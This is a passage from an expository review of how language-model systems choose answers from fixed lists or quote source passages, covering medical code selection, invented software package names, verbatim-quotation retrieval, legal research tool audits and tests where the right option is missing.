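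A better search engine could therefore have prevented only about one in six of these errors. Consistent with this, when the researchers scored the models only on expressions for which the search had found a suitable code, no model improved by more than about 4%. The retriever supplied most of the accuracy, but most of the remaining errors occurred after retrieval. Part of the 49% may also be mistakes in the answer key. For "uso de droga" ("drug use"), the key accepted only one of two codes, one for recreational use and the other for substance abuse, and the researchers concluded from the model's reasoning that the key was wrong.

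Longer lists helped the strongest models slightly. GPT-4.5 improved from 0.856 with ten results to 0.874 with a hundred, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters got steadily worse as the list grew. The first ten results contained no suitable code for 16% of the expressions, and the first 200 contained none for 13%.

### When the model's choice matters more

Having the model choose improves accuracy more when official names differ from the words doctors use. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) matched 1,820 descriptions of neurological signs with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of disease signs and symptoms. GPT-4o got 62% right from memory. A program that took the entry with the most similar embedding got 69% right, and GPT-4o got 85% right when it chose from the 20 most similar entries. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an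 older model, rose from 51% to 88%.

In this test, having a language model choose from the list raised accuracy by 16 percentage points over taking the most similar entry. For "pale fundi", which describes the back of the eye, the most similar entry was "Pale eyelashes", but the model chose "Depigmented fundus". For "bilateral foot drop", it chose "Foot drop" over "Bilateral clubfoot". Embeddings can give too much weight to a shared word like "pale" or "bilateral", whereas a language model can identify the medically important word.

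Accuracy improved as the list grew to 20 candidates and then leveled off. Born and colleagues offered five candidates, from a much smaller vocabulary. An expert had removed 203 vague or malformed descriptions beforehand, which made the test easier in one respect. GPT-3.5-Turbo helped judge whether two terms meant the same thing, but human experts made the final decision.

*KREL* uses a stronger pipeline to choose from a list of more than 70,000 American diagnosis codes. On one set of clinical notes, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.30 when it wrote the codes directly and 0.51 as part of KREL. On another set, the scores were 0.31 and 0.39. Unlike Born and colleagues' study, *KREL* found that retrieval and selection improved F1.

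KREL begins with about 467 candidates for each note, which include about 73% of the correct codes. A second model reranks the candidates and cuts the list to about 49, which include 62% of the correct codes. GPT-4o then keeps about ten codes per note, including 53% of the correct ones. Later steps normally can't recover a correct code once it is dropped, but each cut raises the share of listed codes that are correct, from 1% to 11% and then to 48%.

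The search phrases made the largest difference to recall. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's rewritten descriptions with medical terms that a simpler program had copied from the note, final recall fell from 0.53 to 0.19. The simpler program may also have missed some conditions, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, Born and colleagues' retriever also searched with phrases copied from the record, and better descriptions might have improved their results considerably.

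A designer could avoid retrieval by putting the whole list in the prompt. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) tried this with the 662-page German catalogue of surgical procedures in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*. They gave GPT-5 reports on 100 operations to remove meningiomas, a type of brain tumor. GPT-5 coded 44 reports correctly both with and without the catalogue. Hallucinations fell from 105 to 51 with the catalogue, but the researchers counted real codes that didn't fit the operation as well as codes that don't exist, so the drop doesn't measure invented codes alone.

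Instructions on when to use each code helped far more than the catalogue. GPT-5 got 79 reports right with a set of rules for the most common codes, 70 with example phrases from 50 earlier reports, and 86 with the rules, examples and catalogue together. A list of codes shows which answers exist, but choosing between them often requires knowledge that isn't in the list. The rules and examples covered a single type of operation at one hospital, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

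### Writing first and matching afterwards

The models that Hier and colleagues tested usually gave the right name, or nearly the right name, when working from memory, but attached the wrong identification number to it. This suggests having the model first write what it knows in words and then using an ordinary program to find the code.

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) used both this method and a simple check while building a set of fictional patient records. The language model Kimi 2.5 wrote diagnoses with suggested codes, and software looked up each code in the official American table. The software accepted 83.2% of the 53,746 suggestions unchanged. For the rest, it tried to match the diagnosis name with a description in the table, which settled another 4.5%. A further 7.3% kept an unconfirmed code with a warning, and 5% had no code. The lookup confirmed that an accepted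 code existed and was specific enough for billing, but not that it belonged to the diagnosis.

Park and colleagues discarded all the model's SNOMED CT codes without checking them and searched for each name instead, first for exact matches, then for nearly identical wording and finally for similar embeddings. This produced a code for 88% of the diagnoses and 97.5% of the findings. These figures measure coverage, not accuracy, but they show that a system can use the medical terms a model generates without relying on its codes.

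A hospital could also check the codes a model generates and reject the invalid ones. Yu (2025), who works for a company that sells health care software, describes a system in which a language model proposes diagnosis codes and a set of rules checks them against a knowledge base. Like a mask, this check blocks invalid codes but can still let through valid codes that are wrong.

Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, compared having GPT-4.1 write codes directly with a method they call generation-assisted vector search. In this method, GPT-4.1 lists a patient's likely diagnoses in words, and a search program returns the ten most similar codes for each. On 958 hospital admissions, the method found 20.6% of the codes that the hospital had billed, compared with 18.0% for writing codes directly.

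The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared broad categories of disease instead of full codes. Both methods found about a third of the correct categories. Matching seems to have helped the model get the exact code right once it had the right kind of disease, but it did not help with the diagnosis.

Both methods also returned far too many codes. The matching method produced 136,920, or about 143 per admission, while the hospital had billed about nine per admission. Only about 1% of the codes from either method matched a billed one. Sarvari and colleagues did not report precision, arguing that hospitals don't bill for every valid diagnosis. That is a fair objection, but unbilled diagnoses can hardly account for more than 100 extra codes per patient. The method is better described as a retriever, because a person or another system still has to choose from its results. The researchers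 built it into a product they sell.

In *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models*, Dobbins (2025) had a language model write up to three alternative phrasings of a medical term. Existing search tools looked up the original and the alternatives, and the model then removed unsuitable matches. The alternatives raised candidate recall, and removing matches raised precision. On 5,523 disease mentions in research abstracts, this method improved the F1 of four search tools by 7 to 22 points.

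The pruning worked best when the model judged one candidate at a time and reasoned before answering yes or no. Showing it all the candidates at once was cheaper but less accurate. Dobbins used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna, a small open model. Both are weak by today's standards, so current models may handle a full list better. The results also suggest that even a weak model that knows few codes can be useful for rewording and pruning.

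Matching after writing can also hide mistakes, because a search program can always find a nearest entry. If the model writes a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have, or a condition that doesn't exist, the program may still attach a real code to it. The invented item then becomes a wrong choice from the list, and looking up the code no longer detects it. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting only matches that were similar enough, which is why some of their diagnoses have no SNOMED CT code.

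### Invented software packages

Programmers often build on packages, which are collections of code that other people have published. The public registries for Python (PyPI) and JavaScript (npm) together list about five million packages. A language model may generate a program with instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish a harmful package under the invented name and wait for the model's users to install it.

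Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models. The share of packages they named that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The study repeated a test that Spracklen and colleagues had run on models from 2023 and 2024, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the earlier study's overall figure as 19.7%. The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test. The lowest rate barely changed, from 3.59% in the earlier test to 3.63%.

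Even a lookup can give wrong results if researchers use an outdated list or the wrong kind of name. In earlier versions of the study, Churilov used package lists from 2025, which lacked packages published since. He also counted some correct programs as errors, because the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, Python programs load the package opencv-python as "cv2". In November 2026 he checked every name against the live registries, with two methods and on two days, and compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer. The rates he measured fell by about a fifth.

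Unlike SNOMED CT, package registries let anyone with an email address add an entry. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had since removed. A program that checks only whether a name exists would approve a harmful package for as long as it remained in the registry, so the check protects users only if someone controls what is added.

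Replacing an invented package name with the most similar real one could also be dangerous. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of these differed by one character from the name of a package on the registries' lists. The similar package may not do what the programmer needs, or it may be malicious, since attackers have long published packages under slight misspellings of popular names.

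PackMonitor checks package names as the model generates them and blocks any that are not on its list. The names don't need to be repaired afterwards, but the block is only as safe as the list.

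## Answers in prose: copying source passages, and tools in use

Codes and package names can be chosen from existing lists, but most questions have no such list of answers. A patient who asks how often to test her blood sugar needs a few sentences, and a lawyer may need a page. Selection can still work if the knowledge base is a collection of documents and the candidate answers are passages in them. The model then only chooses which text the system copies into the answer.

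### Copying instead of writing

The open-source library described in KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG* works this way. A retriever finds relevant documents, an extractor picks out the passages relevant to the question, and a template arranges them into an answer with citations. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the library to more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. Their best extractor is a small model that reads the question alongside a passage and labels each token in the passage as evidence or not, so it cannot add its own words. A general language model can also extract passages, but software then has to check its quotations against the source.

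Copying guarantees that the words occur in the source, but they may not answer the question. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions with word-for-word quotations from web pages. Asked who plays Jack's mother in the television comedy *30 Rock*, it quoted a sentence that begins "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy". The quotation is accurate but does not name the actress, Elaine Stritch.

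A quotation can also lose its meaning out of context. In an answer about the right to property in India, GPT-4 quoted the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The source never asserted this. The sentence came from an exam exercise, where it was one of two statements that students had to judge correct or incorrect. Worledge and colleagues found only three faulty citations among the 1,383 they sampled from quoted answers, and all three took a claim out of context.

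Choosing the right passage is harder than copying it exactly. Recski and colleagues tested extractors on 100 pairs of a search query and a retrieved passage, 53 of which were irrelevant. Of the words their best extractor returned, 65% were in text that human readers had marked, and it found 45% of the marked words. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 passages. Mistral Small, a general language model whose prompt encouraged longer extracts, returned nothing for only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant passages. For a query about the number of "downsampled" training examples in a hate speech study, several models quoted text about the size of the dataset that had no information about downsampling.

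These scores come from the tool's makers, who also marked the passages, and the test has only 20 queries. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that experts could disagree about which sentences are relevant, so part of the gap may reflect such disagreement. The gap is still large enough to show that "hallucination-free" in their paper's subtitle refers to the wording of the answers, not their relevance.

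### Writing between the quotations

A string of copied sentences reads badly, so some systems let the model write connecting text. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, use two measures of how much an answer A copies. If f stands for each fragment that the answer shares with the source, and |f| for its length in tokens, then

coverage κ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|

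density δ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|²

Suppose 16 of an answer's 20 tokens come from the source. Coverage is 0.8 however they are arranged, but density is 6.4 if they form two runs of eight and 0.8 if each is copied separately. Density matters because a model can rearrange single copied words into a false statement, as with STOC-TOT.

Long and colleagues prompted four models to copy in three ways: putting copied sentences in order without adding anything, writing short links between copied passages, or revising a draft until it contained enough copied text. The table shows average results for the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of questions. The faithfulness scores come from automatic checkers. The ratings, which work like chess ratings, are based on another language model's comparisons of answers in pairs, and higher ratings mean fewer hallucinations according to that model. Perplexity measures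 how unexpected the wording is to a language model, so lower numbers suggest more fluent text.

| Method | Faithfulness | Hallucination rating | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer with citations | 74.6 | 1477 | 31.3 |
| Copied sentences only | 91.0 | 1573 | 40.3 |
| Copied passages with written links | 80.5 | 1390 | 32.8 |
| Draft revised to copy more | 88.9 | 1583 | 26.1 |

The judge preferred both copied passages alone and ordinary written answers to copied passages joined by written links. Copied passages without links were rated 183 points higher than those with links, which on the Elo scale used in chess means they would win about three comparisons in four. The links also lowered the rating for two of the other three models. This is probably because a link can state a relation that neither passage contains. If one sentence reports that a patient stopped taking a drug and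 another that her rash disappeared, joining them with "as a result" adds the claim that stopping the drug cleared the rash.

The copied sentences scored only 91 for faithfulness, although exact copies should be perfectly faithful. The model may have altered some sentences, since the prompt asked for copying but nothing enforced it, or the checkers may have wrongly marked exact quotations as unfaithful. The revised drafts scored about as well as pure copying and read more smoothly, but a model writes them freely, so nothing guarantees that they are faithful to the source.

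In another design, the model writes the answer and software supplies the quotations. Simon Willison, a programmer, describes an early version that Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies the quotations from the source so that the model cannot change them. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a similar feature for developers using its Claude models. Software divides the documents into sentences, Claude writes a claim and points to the sentences supporting it, and software inserts their exact text.

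Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, meaning they lead to real text in the documents. The model still generates the claim beside each quotation freely, and the mechanism does not ensure that the two agree. According to the documentation, developers who extract data field by field may also get some fields back without a citation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one customer saw "source hallucinations" and formatting problems fall from 10% to zero. This is the customer's own figure. Valid pointers should prevent invented sources, but the figure does not measure how many claims misstate real ones.

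### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Copying can also serve as a repair for answers that a model has already written. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared it with two alternatives on the same answers. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on source documents in which people have marked the unsupported parts. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and a program split these into 7,926 claims. A language model, the verifier, then estimated the probability that the source supports each claim. The 3,014 claims below 50% went to repair, which took one of three forms:

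- Deletion removed every one of these claims.
- Replacement substituted the piece of source text that overlapped most with the claim. If that text failed a check, the software deleted the claim.
- Rewriting had a language model correct the claim. If the new version failed the check, the software tried replacement and then deletion.

In one example, the answer read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the sentence removed both claims. Replacing it gave "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting it gave "She could face 15 years in prison".

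Three language models then judged the repaired answers, and an answer counted as hallucinated if a judge found even one unsupported passage in it. The table shows by how many percentage points each repair reduced the share of hallucinated answers. The figures for replacement are calculated from the differences that Mulakkayala and colleagues report.

| Repair | Claims remaining | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
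|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges found more hallucination when a repair kept more of the original answer, although the Llama judge's difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance. This measure favors deletion, because a shorter answer has less text in which a judge could find hallucination.

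The gap between deletion and replacement is more surprising. The two sets of answers differ only in 766 pieces of text copied from the sources, yet all three judges found hallucinations in more answers from the set that included the copied text. Either the judges rejected genuine source text, or the text was misleading in its new position.

One answer described a restaurant with the claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The software replaced it with a source sentence about the menu, which a reviewer had found "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement passed the check but had nothing to do with ambiance, and the study's measure of retained content counts this wrong choice as a success. Rewriting did better here, cutting the claim to "The ambiance is classy and casual".

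The judges were also unreliable. Of the flagged answers that people had marked as free of hallucination, the Qwen judge correctly passed 26%, the Llama judge 22% and the Gemma judge 2%. Gemma labeled nearly every answer as hallucinated before and after repair, which explains its small reductions. The ranking of the repairs is therefore better established than the size of any effect.

The verifier had a similar problem. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could match to human markings, but those made up only 40% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean. Nobody rated the repaired answers for usefulness, so the study cannot show whether readers would prefer the short, safer version.

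### Audits of legal research tools

Legal research is the best-studied commercial use of answers based on retrieved documents. In 2023 and 2024, vendors advertised that retrieval avoided or eliminated hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of the vendors' products and GPT-4 on 202 legal questions, publicly registered beforehand. Legal experts graded the answers. A second grader who checked 48 of them agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

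An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing sources for its main points. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
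| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. It searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, which often lack the information needed to answer a question. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no documents to consult.

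Later authors have sometimes misread these rates. For example, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes them as the share of responses with fabricated citations, but the definition is much wider, and many of the errors involve real cases. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided. The link to the case worked, so the answer met LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" in a narrow sense.

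Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game *Second Life*. The opinion contains almost those words, but they describe an announcement by the company that ran the game. Copying the whole sentence would have shown readers that the claim was the company's, but copying only the second half would have repeated the mistake. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited the decision that had struck the law down. Quoting the court's summary of the law would have been just as misleading. The tools invented sources entirely less often, though Westlaw's made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

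Newer research systems show the same pattern. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested two retrievers with four language models on 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%, and most of these answers had only one. When GPT-5 with a keyword search answered the data protection questions, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but its answers averaged 18 claims, and 20% of the answers contained an unsupported claim. The error rate per claim must therefore be very low for long answers to be free of errors.

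The same system's 8% figure on the civil code deserves some caution. Counting only claims that the evidence contradicts should give a lower figure, but it gives 17%, perhaps because the two counts use different checking methods. On a separate set of questions that a legal expert wrote about the code, the share of answers with an unsupported claim rose to 34%.

Neither study directly tests selection, because all these systems retrieve documents and then write freely. Their errors show that retrieval alone does not prevent hallucination. GPT-4 had no documents, so comparing it with the commercial tools shows what documents add, but not what would happen if the tools could only quote. The headline rates also combine invented sources with misread ones, which enforced copying would affect very differently.

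No one has published an independent repeat of the audit on the leading products' current versions. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel that August, both after the audit. The closest study is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), in which lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions without knowing who had produced them. Three specialized products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialized products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

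These accuracy scores cannot be compared with the audit's hallucination rates, because Vals AI graded accuracy and sources separately and gave partial credit. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and at least one is a Vals AI customer. All the market leaders are missing, as Legal IT Insider notes in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

Reports from practice suggest misread sources remain a problem. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes Westlaw and LexisNexis tools that cite real cases for principles those cases do not support. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in April 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker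 covers every kind of AI tool and does not count filings without errors, so it shows the problem is growing but not how often any product fails.

### What readers lose when a system only quotes

Worledge and colleagues tested how copying affects an answer's usefulness by showing people the same information in different forms. GPT-4 wrote answers in which quotations supplied 82% of the words, then rewrote each answer more freely. Thirty-one trained crowd workers rated these answers, along with other systems' answers, on 480 questions. About a quarter of the quoted answers that the researchers sampled got less than the top rating for usefulness. When GPT-4 condensed such answers and drew conclusions from the quotations, 90% of the new versions got the top rating.

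Quotation works worst when the answer depends on combining sources. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer contained four accurate sentences, which established that one director was Argentine and the other British, but it left out the conclusion, "no". Just over half of the lower-rated quoted answers to such questions gave the facts without the conclusion. For questions that asked for an explanation suited to a third-grader, 72% of the lower-rated answers were in the wrong style. For instance, a quoted answer about the Episcopal Church kept the words "synodical" and "bicameral". Quoted answers were also longer, averaging 57 words compared with 33 for the condensed versions.

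In return, quotations are much easier to check. Just paraphrasing them increased the time people needed to verify a sentence by more than 40%, and some freer answers took three times as long. Freer answers also had less support. When GPT-4 answered from memory and software looked for sources afterwards, the citations fully supported only 43% of the sentences. For Google's Gemini, as it worked in mid-2024, the figure was 15%. Usefulness ratings did not reflect this weakness, because raters did not have to know whether an answer was true.

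Kunerth's thesis, *Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG* (2026), comes closer to a direct comparison of copying and writing. Kunerth tested VerbatimRAG on CLAPNQ, a set of questions with long answers. Given the correct passages, VerbatimRAG matched the best competing system, which had been trained on the task. The score measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer, which probably favors copying. When the systems had to find the passages themselves, VerbatimRAG fell slightly behind the best system that writes its answers, because it could not make up for a failed search. In a separate comparison of answer quality, its answers were more faithful and concise, but less complete and coherent. The thesis comes from a university where some of the tool's developers work, so it is not fully independent.

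Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for lawyers and researchers who need to find and read relevant passages, and freer writing for tasks such as explaining medical records to patients. A system could also quote its evidence and let the model write only the conclusion. For the two films, the reader could check the word "no" against four short quotations in a few seconds. A conclusion that depends on a dozen passages, or on knowing which court can overrule another, would take much longer to check. Copying the evidence exactly would not make that conclusion more likely to be right.

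## What happens when the right answer is not among the candidates

A system that must choose an entry will give a wrong answer when the right one is not among its candidates, whereas a quotation tool that finds no relevant passage can return nothing. Suppose the retriever searches for "parenchymal infiltrates" and misses "Radiologic infiltrate of lung", and the closest candidate is the procedure "Infiltration". The model has to pick something, so it returns the procedure's code, 231287002. The code exists and was among the candidates, so it passes the automatic checks.

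Sometimes the store contains the right entry but the retriever fails to fetch it, as when Pangu missed an entity in the question. In other cases the store lacks the entry, as with the graph that did not record who plays Ken Barlow. Some questions have no right entry anywhere. For example, about a third of DeepSeek-R1's wrong ICPC-2 codes were for expressions too vague to code. Better search helps only in the first case. In the others, the system has to decline or look outside the store.

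### Early tests with "none of the above"

Researchers usually study this by deleting the right answer from multiple-choice questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which became the right answer whenever the deleted option had been right. Accuracy fell sharply on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration also worsened, because even the largest model chose the new option far too rarely. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help. The same model was well calibrated when it judged one proposed answer at a time as true or false, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

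In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model got right in every order of the options. They then replaced the right answer to the MMLU questions with "none of the above", which GPT-4o chose 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23%. When asked about each wrong option separately, GPT-4o accepted 27% of them as correct and Llama 58%. A model can therefore reliably pick the best option on a list without having ruled out the others.

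In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models and found that scores typically fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and a version of Llama 3 8B from 63.2% to 28.5%. Scores hardly changed when the phrase replaced a wrong option, so the phrase alone did not cause the drop. People also find such questions harder, with average scores falling from 61% to 42% in a study of exams that the paper cites.

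The drop was smallest in mathematics and largest in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem works out the answer first, so it can detect that the answer isn't listed. In business ethics, it has to compare the options, and one of them always ranks highest. Choosing a medical code is more like answering a business ethics question.

Some of the measured drop may come from flawed questions. Deleting the answer "a fetus" from a question about unborn animals, for example, arguably still leaves an acceptable answer, "an embryo." Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, but its judgments matched those of human reviewers on only 72% of a sample.

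### Removing the right answer and penalizing guesses

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, screened their questions more carefully. They took 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and removed the right option from each. They discarded 119 questions because the answer key looked wrong or another option was defensible. One asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key gave "1:04", but "15:60" was also an option.

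For each remaining question, a model could choose one of the nine wrong options or abstain. Kim and Jung told the model that it would score 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and that it should abstain if no option was correct. No answer could earn the 4 points, but they kept them in the prompt so as not to reveal that every option was wrong. They also ran a smaller test on 340 MMLU questions from many subjects, with three wrong options each. The table shows averages over three runs.

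| Model | Accuracy with the right option listed | Forced choice after its removal | Forced choice on questions the model had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
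| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
| **Mixed subjects** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 40.3% | 32.7% |

If a retriever misses the right answer to 160 of 1,000 questions, then at these rates GPT-5 would answer 19 of the 160 wrongly and GPT-4.1-nano would answer 84 wrongly. The figures for Qwen3-8B in mathematics are less certain, because Kim and Jung excluded almost a quarter of its responses as incomplete or unreadable.

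The models' lack of knowledge explains little of this. The last column includes only questions that a model answered correctly in all three runs when the right option was listed, and the rates there are less than eight points lower.

In two of its answers, GPT-5-mini worked out the right answer but chose a wrong option because the right one wasn't listed. Asked for the sum of an infinite series, it calculated about 1.58198, noted that the closest option was 1.618, and chose that. On a question about graphs, it worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 wasn't listed. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6, concluded that "the intended answer must be 6", and chose 6. Software that compared the model's working with its choice could have caught both errors.

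The design has an important gap because models could abstain only when the right option was missing. A program that always abstained would therefore get a perfect score. The forced-choice rates show how often models fail to reject a list that lacks the right answer, but the design can't measure how often they would wrongly reject a list that includes it.

### How confident a model should be before it answers

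The scoring rule implies a threshold. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

4p − 1(1 − p) = 5p − 1

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above 1/5, or 20%. More generally, if a right answer gains G points and a wrong one loses L, the model should answer when

p > L / (G + L)

The penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed follows the same rule, with G set to 1.

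Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2 points, which put the threshold at 11% and 33%. No model's forced-choice rate on the questions it had always solved changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Penalties could still influence models, because a model should abstain under all three rules if its confidence in every option is below 11%, and should choose a wrong option under all three if its confidence in that option is high enough. The penalties were also mild. To require 90% confidence, as a hospital might, the rule would have to deduct 36 points for a wrong answer.

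The wording of the instruction mattered more. The next table shows forced-choice results on the mathematics questions that each model had always solved, with the penalty fixed at 1 point.

| Model | Scoring rule only | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
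| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling models to abstain when unsure made three of the six worse. A model that has just calculated an answer, such as 1.58198, may be sure of it, so the instruction doesn't apply. Telling models to abstain if no option is correct covers this case, and it reduced forced choice in every model.

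The forced-choice rate also depends on how much the model can reason. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to answer without explanation, its rate on all the mathematics questions rose from 16.2% to 81.6%, although its ordinary accuracy also fell sharply.

### Tests of newer models

Kim and Jung tested GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at a low reasoning setting, so a newer model or a higher setting might do better. But two other studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the problem persists in later models, at least outside mathematics.

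*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) measured how often eight models abstained on questions about Arctic science when the right answer was listed and when another wrong option replaced it. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for two of the eight models. Abstention varied much more between models than between the two versions of the list. With the right answer listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra abstained on at most 0.2% of questions, while the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49%.

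Both of these ChatGPT models therefore still chose a wrong option at least 88% of the time when the right one was missing. The Claude models made these errors less often, but mainly because they declined to answer so often in general. To tell whether a model recognizes a missing answer, researchers have to compare how often it abstains when the right answer is present and when it is missing. Here the average difference was only five percentage points.

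*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) had models match groups of questions to a shared pool of options that was missing some of the right answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every test, but still answered 21% of the unanswerable questions on a school reading test, 38% on difficult science questions and 54% on medical questions with images. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of the unanswerable questions on every test.

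### When the wrong options look right

A retriever makes the task harder because it selects the entries most similar to the question. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of similar options on eight open models that can read images. The models had to identify what a photograph showed, such as a crop disease, from up to four named options plus "none of the above" and "I don't know". In 30% of the questions, the right name was missing.

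When the right name was missing and the other options came from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop, the eight models chose a wrong name for 32% to 60% of questions. Five of them did this more often than they chose "none of the above". With options from other datasets, such as a disease of a different plant, seven of the eight rejected the list more often, but they also did so when the right name was listed. Absurd options made the models more inclined to reject any list, but no better at telling which lists to reject. Models answered "I don't know" at most 8.4% of the time, and about equally often whether or not the right name was listed.

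The share of questions with a missing answer can also change which model looks best. If that share is m, then

accuracy = m · (share of bad lists rejected) + (1 − m) · (share of right names chosen when listed)

When the options came from other datasets, a model called Muse-Glimmer rejected 76% of the lists that lacked the right name, but chose the right name only 45% of the time when it was listed. It would rank first of seven models if half of the questions had no right answer among the options, and fourth if a tenth had none. A designer therefore needs to know how often the retriever leaves out the right answer before using such a score to choose a model.

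Video questions show a similar effect. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that most open models detected a missing answer less often when the question was about the order or timing of events. Qwen3-VL chose "none of the above" for 17% of all questions with a missing answer, but for only 9% and 2% of those in the two groups about time. The wrong options in those groups were closer in meaning to the deleted answer (average similarity 0.78, compared with 0.66 elsewhere). Giving the models more video frames improved their ordinary accuracy but made them less likely to detect that the answer was missing. When the prompt did not mention that the answer might be missing, the models' responses almost never raised the possibility.

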